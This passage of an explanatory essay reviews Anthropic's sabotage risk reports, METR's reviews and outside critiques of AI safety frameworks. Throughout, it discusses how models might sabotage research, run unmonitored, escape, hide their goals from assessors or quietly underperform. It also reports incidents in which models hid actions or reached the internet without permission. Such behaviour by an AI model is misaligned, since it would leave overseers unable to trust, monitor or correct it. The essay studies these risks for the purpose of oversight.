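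| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak | |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Swaying decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak | Limited access |

A model's disposition matters most where monitoring is weak. If Anthropic had misjudged the model's disposition, little would stop the model from quietly doing poor safety research, though people were still involved in all the critical work. Anthropic thought such underperformance was unlikely to make a particular experiment take more than four times as long.

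Self-replication turns out to be one of the less worrying pathways. Anthropic suggests that an attempted escape might even reduce risk on balance, because catching the attempt would be very informative and an escaped copy could do relatively little. This fits the view that a model with trusted access is more dangerous than one that can only copy itself.

Anthropic judges the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible", without adding or multiplying these ratings. It warns that a large change in the evidence on training, alignment, safeguards or abilities could raise the risk substantially. Anthropic could not rule out any single condition for sabotage with certainty, so its conclusion depends on several of them probably being missing at once.

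### What METR made of it

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's verdict but found significant problems in its reasoning. METR thought Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how the model's awareness of tests affected its behaviour. It also thought that a small staff survey could easily miss new abilities, and that Anthropic had made too few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

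METR agreed or mostly agreed with three of the four main claims, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide its goals. This uncertainty affects more than one claim, because alignment assessments and capability tests that find no problems are much weaker evidence if the model could have deceived the assessors.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. Before a release, a developer can instead point to its experience with the previous model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, but METR thought the two models differed too much in scale and training for this to be strongly reassuring.

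### The August report

Anthropic's risk ratings rose slightly during 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before, after earlier versions of the model had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. In August, it changed the rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

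The August report has a more formal structure than the one on Opus 4.6. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into a pervasive kind, which would show up in many situations, and a kind that depends on the context. For each of these, as Mowshowitz summarises the method, the risk is

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

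Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic argues that its expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on its being very unlikely to exist, because it considers it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent the harm if it did. Its argument about context-dependent misalignment is similar to the one about known misalignment, but made with less confidence. Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

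However, Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Mowshowitz reports that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail without it. The argument about the whole model therefore still depends heavily on an inability argument, which now concerns whether the models can hide rather than whether they can do the harm.

Mowshowitz accepts the "low" rating but doubts several of the steps. He argues that if a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody had noticed, Anthropic would be unlikely to have prevented the harm. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it assumes. He says its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

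METR had accepted that low risk on all eight listed pathways would indicate low risk overall. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, so success against them is poor evidence about a danger that nobody listed. He seems right about novel dangers, but many unlisted pathways would require the same steps as the listed ones, such as hiding from monitors, and the same safeguards would apply.

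### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI and Google also judge the whole model, but their thresholds play a larger part. OpenAI uses this judgment mainly to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under the February 2025 version of Google's framework, a model that had reached a critical level could not go on general release until a corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. This requirement is an advantage over a report that appears on a schedule. But nobody has to write the safety case until Google recognises that a model has reached the level. If Google's tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody writes the safety case, a fuller argument that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's reports avoid this problem because they do not depend on a model reaching a threshold.

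### Who decides what counts as a good argument

The most common criticism of Anthropic's approach is that it leaves too much to the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "They decide what is a good argument." He thinks a company can always convince itself that a model is safe if the release matters enough to it. The old safety levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least force it to admit when it broke its commitments, and he sees nothing in the new policy that requires a favourable report before a release.

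Williams and Freund at GovAI similarly object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy required an outside review only if both the model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company had significantly redacted the report. They are especially concerned that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, which makes it more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

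Their overall view nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new information about internal models. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive, because a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause.

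Fixed thresholds also leave room for discretion, because the company that sets them can change them. Mowshowitz now expects a leading developer to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic has already replaced its thresholds for replication and AI research. But outsiders are more likely to notice and criticise a changed threshold than a slightly weaker argument in a report of nearly 200 pages.

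### Claiming more than the evidence supports

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue instead that five companies' frameworks, from 2025 and earlier, are overconfident. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the views are their own. To show the problem, they insert words they think are missing from the companies' sentences. For example, where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its models, they add "we believe".

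Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat with substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company that poorly understands a danger should assign it a wide range of risk rather than leave it out. They want companies to publish numerical risk estimates, including one for dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when the total is too high.

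Anthropic's later reports address part of this criticism by stating an overall level of risk, listing their own limitations and discussing what the company may have missed. But they express the level of risk in words, and it is hard to tell how far apart "low" and "very low" are. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of one system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Two months later, it raised a risk label because its view had changed. A number would not make the judgement more accurate, given how uncertain such estimates are, but it would show readers how much the company's view had changed.

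### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defends the rewrite partly by saying that fixed thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result persuades few people.

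Its other reason is collective action. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, the world could end up less safe. One company may also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards on its own. The research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible", and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

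Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping a commitment to pause, because a company can treat an unclear result as if the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic did this when it applied stronger safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra. The case for dropping the commitment therefore depends mostly on the collective action problem. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but reply that Anthropic should then push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

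### Using both

Fixed lines can also go inside an argument. The Opus 4.6 report lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its own conclusion, and several of them are specific enough to check:

- A model scores more than 60% on the test of hidden side tasks.
- A new model goes through at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning as its predecessor.
- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies.
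- Models do nearly all the work in a critical safety or security function, and no expert regularly checks it closely.

The last two concern access and oversight, which an ordinary capability threshold leaves out. METR proposed another line, which would be crossed if a different AI developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. But crossing one of these lines only requires Anthropic to reconsider its argument. The lines would constrain the company more if it could not give a model any further access until it had written a new argument and an outside reviewer had accepted it.

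Such a rule would need reviewers who can see the evidence and publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms, under which a METR team will have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. In November, METR could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted.

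In that November review, METR agreed that the risk was low from models that had plausibly crossed the threshold for AI research. The case shows why it is useful to assess a model's overall risk as well as whether it has crossed a threshold. A company that looked only at the threshold might have treated those models as more dangerous than the reviewers thought they were, but relying only on the overall assessment could have meant missing a sign that the company's margin of safety was shrinking.
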